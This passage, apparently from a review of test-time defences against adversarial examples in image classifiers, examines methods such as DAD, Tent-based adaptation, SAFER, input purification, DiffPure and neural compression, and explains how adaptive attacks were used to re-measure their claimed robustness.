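To repair a flagged image, DAD applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a mixture of slow and fast variations arranged by frequency around a centre. It keeps the frequencies within a radius *r* of the centre, discards the rest and transforms the result back into an image. As with any low-pass filter, a larger radius preserves more of the picture but also more of the perturbation. DAD chooses the radius separately for each image:

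1. Record the label that the base model gives the flagged image. The method assumes that this label is wrong.
2. Filter the image, starting with a radius of 2.
3. Measure how similar the filtered image is to the flagged one, using SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Run the base model ten times on the filtered image with dropout switched on, which disables random parts of the network. Count the share of runs that still give the label from step 1.
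5. If the similarity is greater than this share, accept the radius, increase it by 2 and repeat from step 2, up to a radius of 16. Otherwise stop.
6. Classify the image as filtered with the last accepted radius, or with a radius of 2 if none was accepted.

The share in step 4 stands for how much of the attack has survived the filter. Suppose that the base model calls an attacked photograph of a horse a truck, and that the search produces these made-up values:

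| Radius | Similarity | Runs that still say "truck" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 of 10 | accept |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1 of 10 | accept |
| 6 | 0.68 | 3 of 10 | accept |
| 8 | 0.77 | 6 of 10 | accept |
| 10 | 0.84 | 9 of 10 | stop |

DAD would use the radius of 8. The ten runs add information only if the base model contains dropout layers, since otherwise they all give the same answer. The search also checks only whether the label changes at a given radius, so the new label may be "deer" rather than "horse".

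### What the 37.37% measures

The table shows results for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without DAD, the model classifies 93.07% of clean images correctly. The attack budget is 8/255. IFGSM is the iterated version of FGSM, here with very small steps.

| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Accuracy under attack, without DAD | With DAD | Clean accuracy with DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
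| PGD | 92.64% | 4.63% | 0.45% | 36.38% | 89.01% |
| IFGSM | 79.70% | 9.15% | 5.90% | 35.44% | 85.49% |
| AutoAttack | 91.42% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 37.37% | 93.05% |

The filter limits these results more than the detector does, since even detecting every AutoAttack image would raise accuracy only to 40.25%. Choosing the radius well matters on CIFAR-10, where random radii gave 24.82% and a fixed radius of 4 gave 22.37%. But 4 was the most common choice across several datasets, and a better fixed value for CIFAR-10 might have narrowed the gap. On MNIST, the fixed radius gave 48.76%, compared with 45.81% for individually chosen radii.

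Nayak and colleagues computed all three attacks against the base model alone and report none computed through the detector or the filter. The 37.37% is therefore accuracy under an attack that did not account for the defence, although AutoAttack would be a demanding test if it ran on the whole system. The result is good evidence that removing high frequencies often removes perturbations made for the base model, but little evidence of how well DAD would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

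The same caution applies to the paper's comparison with models trained for robustness, the best of which scored 54.43% under AutoAttack. That attack used the full model under attack, so even the 17-point gap probably overstates DAD's advantage.

An adaptive attack looks easy to set up. Write *D* for the detector's estimate that an image has been attacked. The attacker could maximise

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) − *c* · *D*(*f*(*x* + *δ*))

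where the constant *c* sets how much weight to put on avoiding detection. The detector is a small network on top of the base model's scores, so the gradient passes through both without BPDA. If the detector misses the image, DAD doesn't filter it, and the attacker faces only the base model, which has no robustness. The filter may therefore not matter at all.

The detector missed about a fifth of the IFGSM images but 7% of the PGD images, and IFGSM was the less effective attack against the base model. In DAD++, a 2023 extension, Nayak and colleagues remark that strong attacks are easier to detect than weak ones. These results hint that an attacker who pushes an image only just across the decision boundary might escape detection more often.

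An attacker could also try to trigger the detector on images that the base model classifies correctly. The filter would then search for a radius that changes the correct label. Neither paper tests this, and only an experiment could show how much of the 37.37% would remain under either attack.

### The data that "data-free" leaves out

DAD uses labelled images from an unrelated dataset, the unlabelled test images, and attacked versions of those test images. The choice of unrelated dataset seems to matter little for CIFAR-10. Replacing TinyImageNet with handwritten digits reduced the share of AutoAttack images detected from 91.42% to 86.08%.

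The attacked test images are a more serious requirement. A real defender would have to receive many attacks before the detector could adapt, and the early ones would arrive before it had. Since the base model is available, the defender could instead attack incoming images itself, but it would then know which copies were attacked and could train the detector with labels.

The detector also appears to depend on the kind of attack in the mix. The share of clean images it flagged ranged from 0.04% to 9.15% across attacks, although the clean images and the base model were the same, so Nayak and colleagues evidently adapted a separate detector for each attack. In the later DAD++ experiments, however, a single detector adapted to a half-and-half mix of PGD and AutoAttack images still raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 32.55%. Adaptation also worked with as few as 498 photographs in one dataset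 of office objects.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Clean and attacked images were about equally common in DAD's main tests. Suppose instead that one input in 100 is attacked. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are then attacked and 9,900 are clean, and the detection rates above give these numbers:

| Attack | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
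| AutoAttack | 91 | 4 | 96% |
| PGD | 93 | 458 | 17% |
| IFGSM | 80 | 906 | 8% |

In the PGD case, five out of six flagged images are clean. The AutoAttack row looks much better, but its very low false-alarm rate may not be typical. With ResNet-34 instead of ResNet-18, the rate was 1.76%, which would produce 174 false alarms, and only about a third of the flagged images would be adversarial.

False alarms lower accuracy because the filter searches for a change of label, and if the original label was right, the new one is wrong. In the PGD experiment, the detector flagged 4.63% of clean images and clean accuracy fell by 4.06 points, so nearly every false alarm turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If one input in 100 were attacked, the ResNet-18 would classify about 9,214 of the 10,000 inputs correctly without DAD and about 8,848 with it. DAD would improve overall accuracy only if at least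 about one input in ten were attacked, or one in five for IFGSM. A defender might still accept the lower accuracy if the errors an attacker causes are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

Even these calculations may be too favourable, because they assume that the detector adapts equally well when attacks are rare. The diversity term makes that less likely. For a detector that is certain about every image, the entropy and diversity terms add up to −0.55 if it flags half the images, but only −0.04 if it flags one in 100. Training minimises this sum, so on a realistic stream the two terms push the detector towards thousands of false alarms, and only the pseudo-label term could counteract them.

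The closest test is in DAD++, where Nayak and colleagues varied the mix from two attacked images per clean one to two clean images per attacked one. As the share of clean images grew, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.27% to 7.90% with PGD and from 0.96% to 6.66% with AutoAttack. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, it rose from 3.79% to 22.86% with AutoAttack but fell from 7.25% to 3.00% with PGD. Three of the four results fit the concern about the diversity term, but attacked images made up at least a third of every mix.

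### Softer decisions and models behind an interface

DAD++ reduces the damage from false alarms by replacing the yes-or-no decision with a graded one. Every image goes through the filter, but the detector's estimate that the image is clean, *p*, sets a minimum radius:

radius used = max( image width × *p*, radius chosen by the search )

For a CIFAR-10 image with *p* = 0.9, the minimum is about 29, which leaves the picture practically unchanged. With *p* = 0.1, the minimum is about 3, so the search usually determines the value used.

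The graded decision in DAD++ helped most on CUB, where DAD had done the most harm to clean accuracy. With PGD images in the mix, DAD had reduced clean accuracy from 75.33% to 63.05%. DAD++ raised it to 70.97%, while accuracy under attack fell from 30.60% to 28.93%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 89.55% to 91.42% and accuracy under attack fell from 35.34% to 33.55%. Like DAD, DAD++ reports no attack through the detector and filter, so the graded decision improves accuracy on clean images but adds no evidence about robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

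Both versions need the base model's output scores, and the radius search needs access to its dropout layers. Some of the same researchers developed a separate defence, DBMA, for models that the defender can only query (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022, *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*). They first copy the model. To do this, they train a generator with the help of substitute images, use the original model to label the generator's images, and train a ResNet-18 to predict the same labels.

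The defence then uses a wavelet transform to separate each image into a coarse picture and finer details, and keeps the coarse picture and the largest 16% of the detail values. A second network, trained with the help of the copy, then tries to restore the useful details that this step removes.

The attacker in the main test knows more than the attacker in DAD's test, because it copies the *defended* system, using the same technique as the defender, and computes perturbations against that copy. AlexNet, an older and smaller network, served as both the hidden model and the attacker's copy. In this setup, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.55% to 40.56% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.58% to 73.77%. The wavelet stage alone gave 21.34% under attack, so the restoring network contributed more than half of the gain.

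This test is more informative than DAD's because the copied system includes the defence. But the attacker has only an imitation, and the defence may also have made the system harder to imitate. In that case, part of the gain would disappear if the attacker obtained a better copy or refined each perturbation by querying the real system.

### When the model itself changes

DAD adapts a detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. Other methods update the classifier on the test inputs, an approach called test-time adaptation. Its original purpose was to help a model handle changed conditions, such as snow on a camera or drawings in place of photographs. But because the model learns from its inputs, an attacked input can affect how it classifies other people's images.

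Many of these methods work through batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature *z* inside the network:

*z*′ = *γ* · (*z* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

An ordinary model uses a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* saved from training. Tent, a widely used adaptation method, recomputes both from each batch of test images, then takes one gradient step on *γ* and *β* to make the model's predictions more confident.

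An attacker can exploit both steps. Suppose a feature averages 0 over 19 clean images, and the attacker adds one image on which it is 20. The batch mean becomes 1, and the layer subtracts 1 from this feature for every image in the batch. Damage from the gradient step lasts longer because the changed *γ* and *β* carry over to later batches. If the model has misclassified an attacked image, making its prediction more confident reinforces the mistake.

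*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses PGD to alter a few images in a batch so that the adapted model gives a chosen wrong label to a clean image in the same batch. When the attacker controlled 5% of the batch, this succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added blur, noise and weather effects. The attacker needs a lot of access, including the model's current weights and the other images in the batch. The main tests also did not limit how much the malicious images could be altered. Methods that adapt to one image at a time and then reset the model avoid this problem.

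Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *MedBN* that discarding suspicious images before the update doesn't work well. Existing filters remove images that the model classifies with low confidence, but it tends to classify malicious images with high confidence. When 20% of the images in a batch were malicious, malicious images still made up at least 15% of those that passed the filters.

Park and colleagues replace the batch mean with the median. An attacker can move a mean any distance with one extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. This protects only part of the layer, because *σ* still comes from an average of squared distances, which one extreme value can inflate. Using a median for *σ* too gave a strong defence but reduced ordinary accuracy too much.

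### Averaging the views before each update

SAFER, the method in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, can be added to an existing adaptation method. It combines the predictions on the original image and four altered copies, and that method then learns from the combined prediction instead of the prediction on the original image alone.

The combination gives more weight to views that agree. For each view *v*, which is either the original or one of the copies, SAFER computes a reliability *r*ᵥ, the average correlation between that view's features and those of the other views across the batch. It sets negative values to zero, drops the view with the lowest value and divides the rest by their sum:

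*w*ᵥ = *r*ᵥ / (sum of the remaining *r*), and combined prediction = Σ *w*ᵥ *p*ᵥ

If the original has a reliability of 0.20 and the copies have 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.35, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.30, 0.275, 0.25 and 0.175. The reasoning is that every copy is blurred or filtered, so the original keeps more of the perturbation and disagrees with the rest. But the weights are the same for the whole batch, so if half the images are attacked and SAFER drops their originals, it also drops the originals of the clean images.

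Koziak and Guo tested their method, SAFER, mainly on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model trains on three of these styles and adapts to the fourth. The attacker has no access to the deployed model and computes PGD perturbations on a separate one, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the average accuracy over the four styles.

| Method | No inputs attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
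|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.35% | 53.08% | 27.83% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.59% | 80.12% | 75.82% |
| Tent with SAFER, plain average | 84.34% | 80.39% | 76.78% |
| Tent with SAFER, weighted average | 84.55% | 80.75% | 79.83% |

The same model without adaptation averages 80.1% on clean inputs and 37.6% when all are attacked. Tent therefore gains about five points on a clean stream and loses about ten on a fully attacked one. Batch normalisation with the median didn't prevent this loss and averaged 25.0%, but its guarantee doesn't cover batches that are mostly attacked.

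SAFER improves Tent's accuracy by 52 points when every input is attacked, but JPEG compression alone improves it by 48. Weighting the views and dropping the worst adds three points over a plain average, and much less when only half the inputs are attacked. SAFER also processes five images for every input, so in this test JPEG provides most of the improvement with less computation.

Learning from the combined predictions seems to help. When every image in a stream of paintings was attacked, an ensemble that averaged the views but never updated the model ended at about 47% accuracy. Tent reached about 75% with SAFER, but only about 4% alone. The model can therefore still learn something about the new style from attacked images, provided that the predictions it learns from are mostly right.

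Koziak and Guo also tested SAFER against stronger attacks, again on paintings. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack on the attacker's separate model barely changed SAFER's accuracy (73.10% and 73.31%). They then attacked SAFER itself with EOT. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% with one random draw per step, and to 6–7% with eight, close to the 1–2% of Tent alone. The weighted and plain averages did equally badly. This attack differentiated through the random copies but not through the model's updates, which an attacker with full knowledge could also exploit.

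## Does optimising or purifying each input before classification help?

DAD changes only the images that it flags as attacked. Other defences solve a small optimisation problem for every image, and Croce and colleagues divide them into two groups. Input purification changes the image and passes it to a fixed model. Model adaptation leaves the image unchanged and alters the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). In both cases, designers hope that clean images will need almost no correction and attacked ones a lot, so that the defence adds robustness with little loss of clean accuracy.

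### An attack in reverse, and a correction at every layer

The anti-adversary, which Alfarra and colleagues published in 2022, purifies the input by running an attack backwards. An attacker changes pixels to make the model less sure of the right class, and this defence changes them to make the model surer of the class it already favours:

1. Run the model on the incoming image *x* and note the predicted class *ŷ*.
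2. Compute the gradient of *L*(*f*(*x*), *ŷ*), the loss with the prediction standing in for the true label.
3. Move the pixels against this gradient, so that the loss falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, then classify the changed image.

Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained base model. But if the base model classifies an attacked image of a horse as a deer, the defence only increases its confidence in that label. Apart from rare numerical accidents, the defended system gives every image the same label as the base model, so any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

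The defence changes the loss by pushing nearly every prediction towards certainty, where cross-entropy is almost flat and PGD has little gradient to follow. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, not its confidence. With 10,000 queries, RayS left accuracy at 66.6% both with and without the defence. Perturbations computed on the base model reduced accuracy in both cases to 63.7%.

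Chen and colleagues (2021) adapt the model instead. They assume that the activations of clean images stay close to a simple, low-dimensional surface, and that an attack drives them further from it at each layer. Their defence pushes the activations back:

1. Before deployment, run training images through the network and find the few directions in which each layer's activations vary most.
2. For an incoming image, rebuild each layer's activations from those directions alone. The difference between the original and the rebuilt activations is the error.
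3. Add an offset *u*ᵢ to the output of each layer *i*, and adjust all the offsets together by gradient descent to reduce the error.
4. Run the network again with the final offsets and use that prediction.

A defender without training data cannot carry out step 1. Chen and colleagues claimed 50% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, but only 11% at the usual 8/255. They thought an adaptive attack was infeasible, since it would have to steer the offsets to zero and compute a gradient through the whole optimisation. Neither argument holds, because the defence can fail with offsets far from zero, and the attacker can treat the finished offsets as constants and compute the gradient through only the final run.

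Croce and colleagues rebuilt this defence and measured 34.5% accuracy at 2/255 when the attack targeted only the base model. With the simplified gradient, 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%. APGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, reduced it to 5.6%.

### Nine defences measured again

These were two of nine published defences that Croce and colleagues attacked in 2022. They built a separate attack for each, mostly from APGD, BPDA and EOT, and usually tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table lists the defences by first author. The budget is 8/255 for every defence except Chen's, which has 2/255.

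| Defence | What it optimises for each input | Claimed | Re-measured | Base model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Features, through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen | Activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu | Pixels, to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra | Pixels, towards the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
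| Shi | Pixels, to make altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian | Pixels, to look clean to a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang | Pixels, to look clean to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | Pixels, to restore the similarity of altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon | Pixels, with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

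Every claim of robustness was too high. Five of the defences (Kang, Wu, Alfarra, Hwang and Mao) started from an adversarially trained model, and none made it more robust. Four scored lower than the base model. Three of those lost only one or two points, about the size of the sampling error, but Hwang's defence lost 5.5, which is harder to attribute to chance. It had seemed to gain almost seven points when the perturbations came from the base model.

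The other four started from models with little or no robustness, and only Yoon's gained much. It adds noise to the image, cleans it with a generative model and averages the predictions over ten such runs, so it resembles the later diffusion purifiers described below. Hwang's defence also appeared to help on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack cut this to 25.0%, and ordinary adversarial training reaches more than 40% on the same dataset.

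Optimising or purifying each input takes considerable extra computation, even where it doesn't help. Shi's method takes 518 times as long as the base model because it tries eleven limits on how far it can change the image, with five gradient steps for each.

### Two ways the original tests went wrong

The original test of Mao's defence had the same flaw as the test of Kang's: most of the transferred images were still clean. Mao and colleagues' results were suspicious because their defence scored 67.8% under AutoAttack but 63.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which should normally be the weaker of the two. When Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer with the most damaging perturbation found for every image, accuracy dropped from 67.0% to 63.9%. This was still higher than the base model's 59.4% under the same attack, and the gain disappeared only when the complete defence was attacked.

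The other common fault was using a poor gradient through the defence's own optimisation. The 51.0% accuracy reported for Shi's method came from single-step FGSM perturbations of the base model. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, whereas BPDA with an identity function would use only the gradient at the final, purified image. Averaging pushes the whole purification path towards a wrong class, and after 1,000 iterations accuracy was 3.7%. The original evaluation of Yoon's defence used BPDA unnecessarily, since the purifier consists of ordinary network passes whose gradient standard software can compute. Ten steps of APGD with that gradient, each averaged over 200 random draws, cut accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%.

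Croce and colleagues advise testers to begin with perturbations computed on the base model and on other public models, including perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label. Testers should then use gradient-free attacks to check that the defended model is more robust than the base model. Next, they should attack the full system with several losses and restarts, using true gradients where possible and more than one substitute otherwise. An attack designed for a specific defence should also do more damage than a generic one. The attacks that Mao's and Hwang's groups designed did less damage than generic ones, a sign that those attacks were flawed.

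### The low-entropy method of 2025

The nine defences date from 2020 to 2022, so these results don't establish whether newer methods work. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, added a new idea to Shi's defence and repeated the attack that had broken it.

The REAL method builds on the observation that models often misclassify attacked images with high confidence (low entropy). It first changes the pixels to raise the entropy, which moves the image back towards the decision boundary, and then changes them again to lower it, in the hope that the image ends up in the right class. Both stages also reduce the error on an auxiliary task, such as giving the same prediction for an image and its rotated copy. The classifier must learn this task during training, so REAL can't protect a model that was trained without it.

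Adding REAL to Shi's method raised a ResNet-18's lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 58.3% across seven attacks that were not designed to counter the defence. It also reduced clean accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8% and increased the time per image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds.

Under the attack that averages gradients over intermediate images, REAL kept 18.7% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for Shi's method alone. Ma and colleagues read this as significant protection against an attacker with full knowledge. The result is weak evidence of that, because the same attack left an undefended WideResNet, a larger network, with 17.2% accuracy, while plain PGD reduced an undefended network of that type to 0.00% in their main test. Ma and colleagues also suggest that REAL works partly because it makes the gradient direction harder to find, which is how gradient masking works.

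The paper's highest scores, above 92% under every attack, come from adding REAL to Yoon's purifier, but Ma and colleagues report no adaptive attack on that combination. Yoon's purifier alone scored 86.8% in the same PGD test, but only 33.7% when the attack was adapted to it.

### Add noise, then remove it

Diffusion models gave purification a much stronger generator. The best-known method is DiffPure, from Nie and colleagues (2022). A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise, but DiffPure starts from a noisy version of the incoming image:

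1. Choose a noise level *t*, high enough to drown the perturbation but low enough to leave the horse recognisable.
2. Mix the incoming image *x* with random noise: *x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · noise, where *a*ₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as *t* grows.
3. Let the network estimate the noise in *x*ₜ and remove a little of it. Most versions also add a small amount of fresh noise. Repeat until the noise level is zero.
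4. Classify the result.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them further from the clean images. The average distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. These results contradict the usual explanation that the denoiser brings the attacked image back towards the clean one.

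One proposed explanation for the protection is compression of the space around the image. If the random draws stay fixed, slightly different versions of an image all end up close to the same new image. A cloud of perturbed images shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The attacker's change shrinks in the same way, so it is less likely to move the image across a decision boundary. More noise gave more compression and more robustness. With fixed draws, accuracy under attack rose from 1.0% at noise level 20 to 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150.

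### Whose images did the generator learn from?

DiffPure can use a diffusion model that somebody else has trained, but for CIFAR-10 that model has usually learned from CIFAR-10's own training set.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested how much this matters. They protected the same CIFAR-10 classifier with each of three generators in turn, and attacked the generator and classifier together with perturbations of up to 8/255.

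| Generator's training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 35.5% |
| CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 plus ImageNet pictures) | 90.4% | 37.9% |
| Food photographs | 82.8% | 7.7% |

Only the food generator was trained without CIFAR-10 images, and it provided little protection. CINIC-10 includes the CIFAR-10 images, so the good result from the generator trained on it doesn't show that a generator trained on broader data can replace one trained on CIFAR-10. A generator trained on varied photographs from other sources might do better than the food generator, but the experiment didn't test one.

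### From 71% to about 43%

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Yuezhang and Wei report that later groups measured 46.84% and 45.83% using better gradients. Du and colleagues then computed exact gradients and attacked 510 images.

| Gradient used by the attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, average of 50 purifications | 86.1% |
| Adjoint approximation (original paper) | 70.6% |
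| Two later estimates | 46.8% and 45.8% |
| Exact gradient with EOT, one purification | 45.7% |
| Exact gradient with EOT, average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |

The original attack approximated the gradient to save memory. Software normally computes a gradient by storing the intermediate results of every layer, and a diffusion purifier may run its network several hundred times for one image. The adjoint method avoids storing these results by solving a second equation backwards from the final image. This takes little memory but only approximates the gradient of the steps that the defender runs, as *NADD* (2026) also points out. Even fairly small errors can flip the gradient signs that PGD follows.

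Du and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which gives the exact gradient without storing everything. On the way forward, the attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. On the way back, the attacker reruns one step at a time from its saved image and multiplies the gradients together:

∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ = ∂*L*/∂*x*ₜ₋₁ · ∂*x*ₜ₋₁/∂*x*ₜ

With checkpointing, the graphics card never has to hold more than one step in memory, but the computation takes about twice as long. In a test on a related purifier, the ordinary method ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing handled all 1,500.

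That purifier, from *Stochastic Security*, moves each image towards regions that a network rates as natural, adding some random noise at every step. The paper reported 54.9% robust accuracy, measured with BPDA because of the memory problem. Du and colleagues trained a smoother version, which kept 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under the exact gradient. Most of this defence's apparent robustness therefore came from the approximation. DiffPure kept much more accuracy, though still far less than the best adversarially trained models.

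On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure had 22% accuracy against an attack using the exact gradient, compared with the 40.9% reported in the original paper. The new test used only 100 images, so the 22% has a standard error of about four points.

### Counting the outcome of a random defence

Even with exact gradients, the measured accuracy depends on how the tester handles the randomness in purification. Averaging predictions over 50 purifications makes the majority outcome more reliable, so it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.1% under the weak BPDA attack but lowered it under the attack that uses exact gradients.

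DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, which seemed to agree with the estimates above. But when Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack and sent its perturbed images through 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.6%. They point out that an attack can look stronger than it is if it is counted as successful the first time purification fails.

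However, an attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one success. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. With DiffPure, the classifier labelled 40.6% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 17.7% correctly in all ten submissions. This inconsistency also affects ordinary users. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0%, but only 73.7% of them were labelled correctly every time.

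Yuezhang and Wei gave the attacker the exact random draws that the defender would use. This reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy to 23.7%, from 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. They call the 23.7% the genuine part of the robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking by randomness. That claim is too strong for a defender who draws new noise each time, because an adaptive white-box attacker doesn't know the future draws. The 23.7% is better understood as the robustness of one fixed version of the purifier. This figure would apply in practice if the defender reused a random seed that the attacker could learn.

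### Why BPDA suits a blur better than a diffusion model

The simplest form of BPDA, which uses the identity function as its substitute, assumes that the purifier's output resembles its input and that a small change to one pixel produces roughly the same change in the output. A blur meets these assumptions closely enough because it spreads a change to one pixel over the neighbouring pixels but keeps it in about the same place and with the same sign.

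A diffusion model satisfies neither assumption. Its output is further from the clean image than the attacked input was, and Yuezhang and Wei found that the model largely preserves changes that lead to another natural-looking image and suppresses the rest. An attacker who uses the identity function therefore wastes much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will erase.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes BPDA as suitable for non-differentiable purifiers but ineffective against diffusion. New purifiers still rely on it. *PurSAMERE* (2026) acknowledges that BPDA gives an approximate gradient, and uses up to 200 steps to obtain a strong attack. Extra steps can average out random errors in the gradient, but not a consistent bias towards the wrong pixels. Results obtained with BPDA therefore aren't comparable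 with those from exact gradients.

### Purifying with a flow

Collaert and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a flow, which learns a direct route from one kind of image to another. For their deterministic version, they attacked clean images to obtain pairs, with *x*₀ the attacked image and *x*₁ the clean one. They then trained a network *v* on points along the straight line between the two:

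*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁, with *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*) ≈ *x*₁ − *x*₀

At test time, the purifier starts from the incoming image and follows the directions the network gives. It doesn't need to add noise, so it does very little harm to clean images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0% with the purifier and 95.8% without it. The training pairs require clean images and a known attack, so this version is not data-free.

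With the purifier, accuracy was 92.2% under a defence-unaware PGD attack that targeted only the classifier, but 1.2% under DiffHammer, an adaptive attack on the purifier and classifier together. The purifier had learned to undo one kind of perturbation, and an attacker who knew this could make another kind.

A second version adds noise much as DiffPure does and needs no examples of attacks. It kept 43.1% under DiffHammer, compared with DiffPure's 40.6%. The test used 512 images, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs, so this is at best a small improvement. Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested is practically viable against an attacker with full access to the gradients.

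### Compression that invents detail

Some newer compressors use neural networks trained to make the decompressed picture look real, whereas JPEG leaves visible artefacts. If the compressed file doesn't record the exact texture of a tree's leaves, the decoder generates a plausible one. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, examined whether this realism makes a compressor a better purifier. Realistic output should more closely resemble the images the classifier was trained on, and the generated detail may cover the perturbation.

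They placed several compressors in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet. One of them, CRDR, has adjustable realism, so they could vary realism without switching compressors. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 images under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 and gradients taken through the compressor.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
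| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Part of the advantage comes from better clean accuracy. But after 400 steps, the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the other version only 17%, so realism also made the attack harder. The number of steps mattered just as much. Räber and colleagues report that CRDR beat an adversarially trained model, 35.9% to 33.2%, but those figures come from ten-step attacks. Longer attacks lowered CRDR's accuracy by about 17 points, whereas the adversarially trained model that Pérez and colleagues tested lost about one point between 5 and 100 steps.

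Hyperprior, another compressor, kept 78.8% accuracy under PGD with gradients through the compressor, almost exactly its clean accuracy. Replacing those gradients with random numbers made no difference, so they gave the attack no useful information. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used its gradients for BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%. Exact gradients are therefore more useful to an attack than approximate ones only if the loss is reasonably smooth.

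CRDR does better on this check. At 4/255, attacks using its true gradients did more damage than attacks using the imitation network's gradients, and its accuracy fell almost to zero as the attack budget grew. But the loss surface was about six times as rough with CRDR as with the classifier alone, at both levels of realism. Some gradient masking may therefore remain, and a better attack could reduce the 19.2% further.

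Compression with CRDR makes classification about four times slower, while the diffusion purifier in the same comparison made it more than 7,200 times slower. But like the defences that Croce and colleagues tested, CRDR does not improve a robust base model. When Räber and colleagues put it in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, accuracy fell for every one.

### One purifier as a guide to the others

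Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not protect a classifier, because attacks can transfer between purifiers. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers, including blurs, JPEG and DiffPure. They used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every system had classified correctly. At a budget of 4/255, the perturbations fooled the other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, without querying them.

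The attacker's task was easier because every purifier fed the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew. That can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion purifiers. Few changes survive a strong purifier, and many of those that do apparently survive other purifiers too.

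## Why do test-time defences for CLIP report such large gains?

Many recent test-time defences protect CLIP rather than a classifier trained for one dataset, and their reported gains are among the largest in the field. Undefended CLIP classifies almost no attacked images correctly, while defended versions often score between 50% and 90%. Nearly all of these scores were measured on perturbations computed against CLIP without the defence. In the most extreme cases, the perturbation also reveals the correct label, so the defended model classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

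### Why researchers turned to CLIP

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the 400 million captioned images it was trained on. Anyone can run the model or compute an attack on it, but outsiders can't repeat its training with attacked images added.

CLIP also makes it easy to test one defence on many tasks. It represents images and descriptions such as "a photo of a horse" as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares their directions. A new task needs only a new list of class names, so a single paper can cover 16 datasets, from pets and cars to satellite images.

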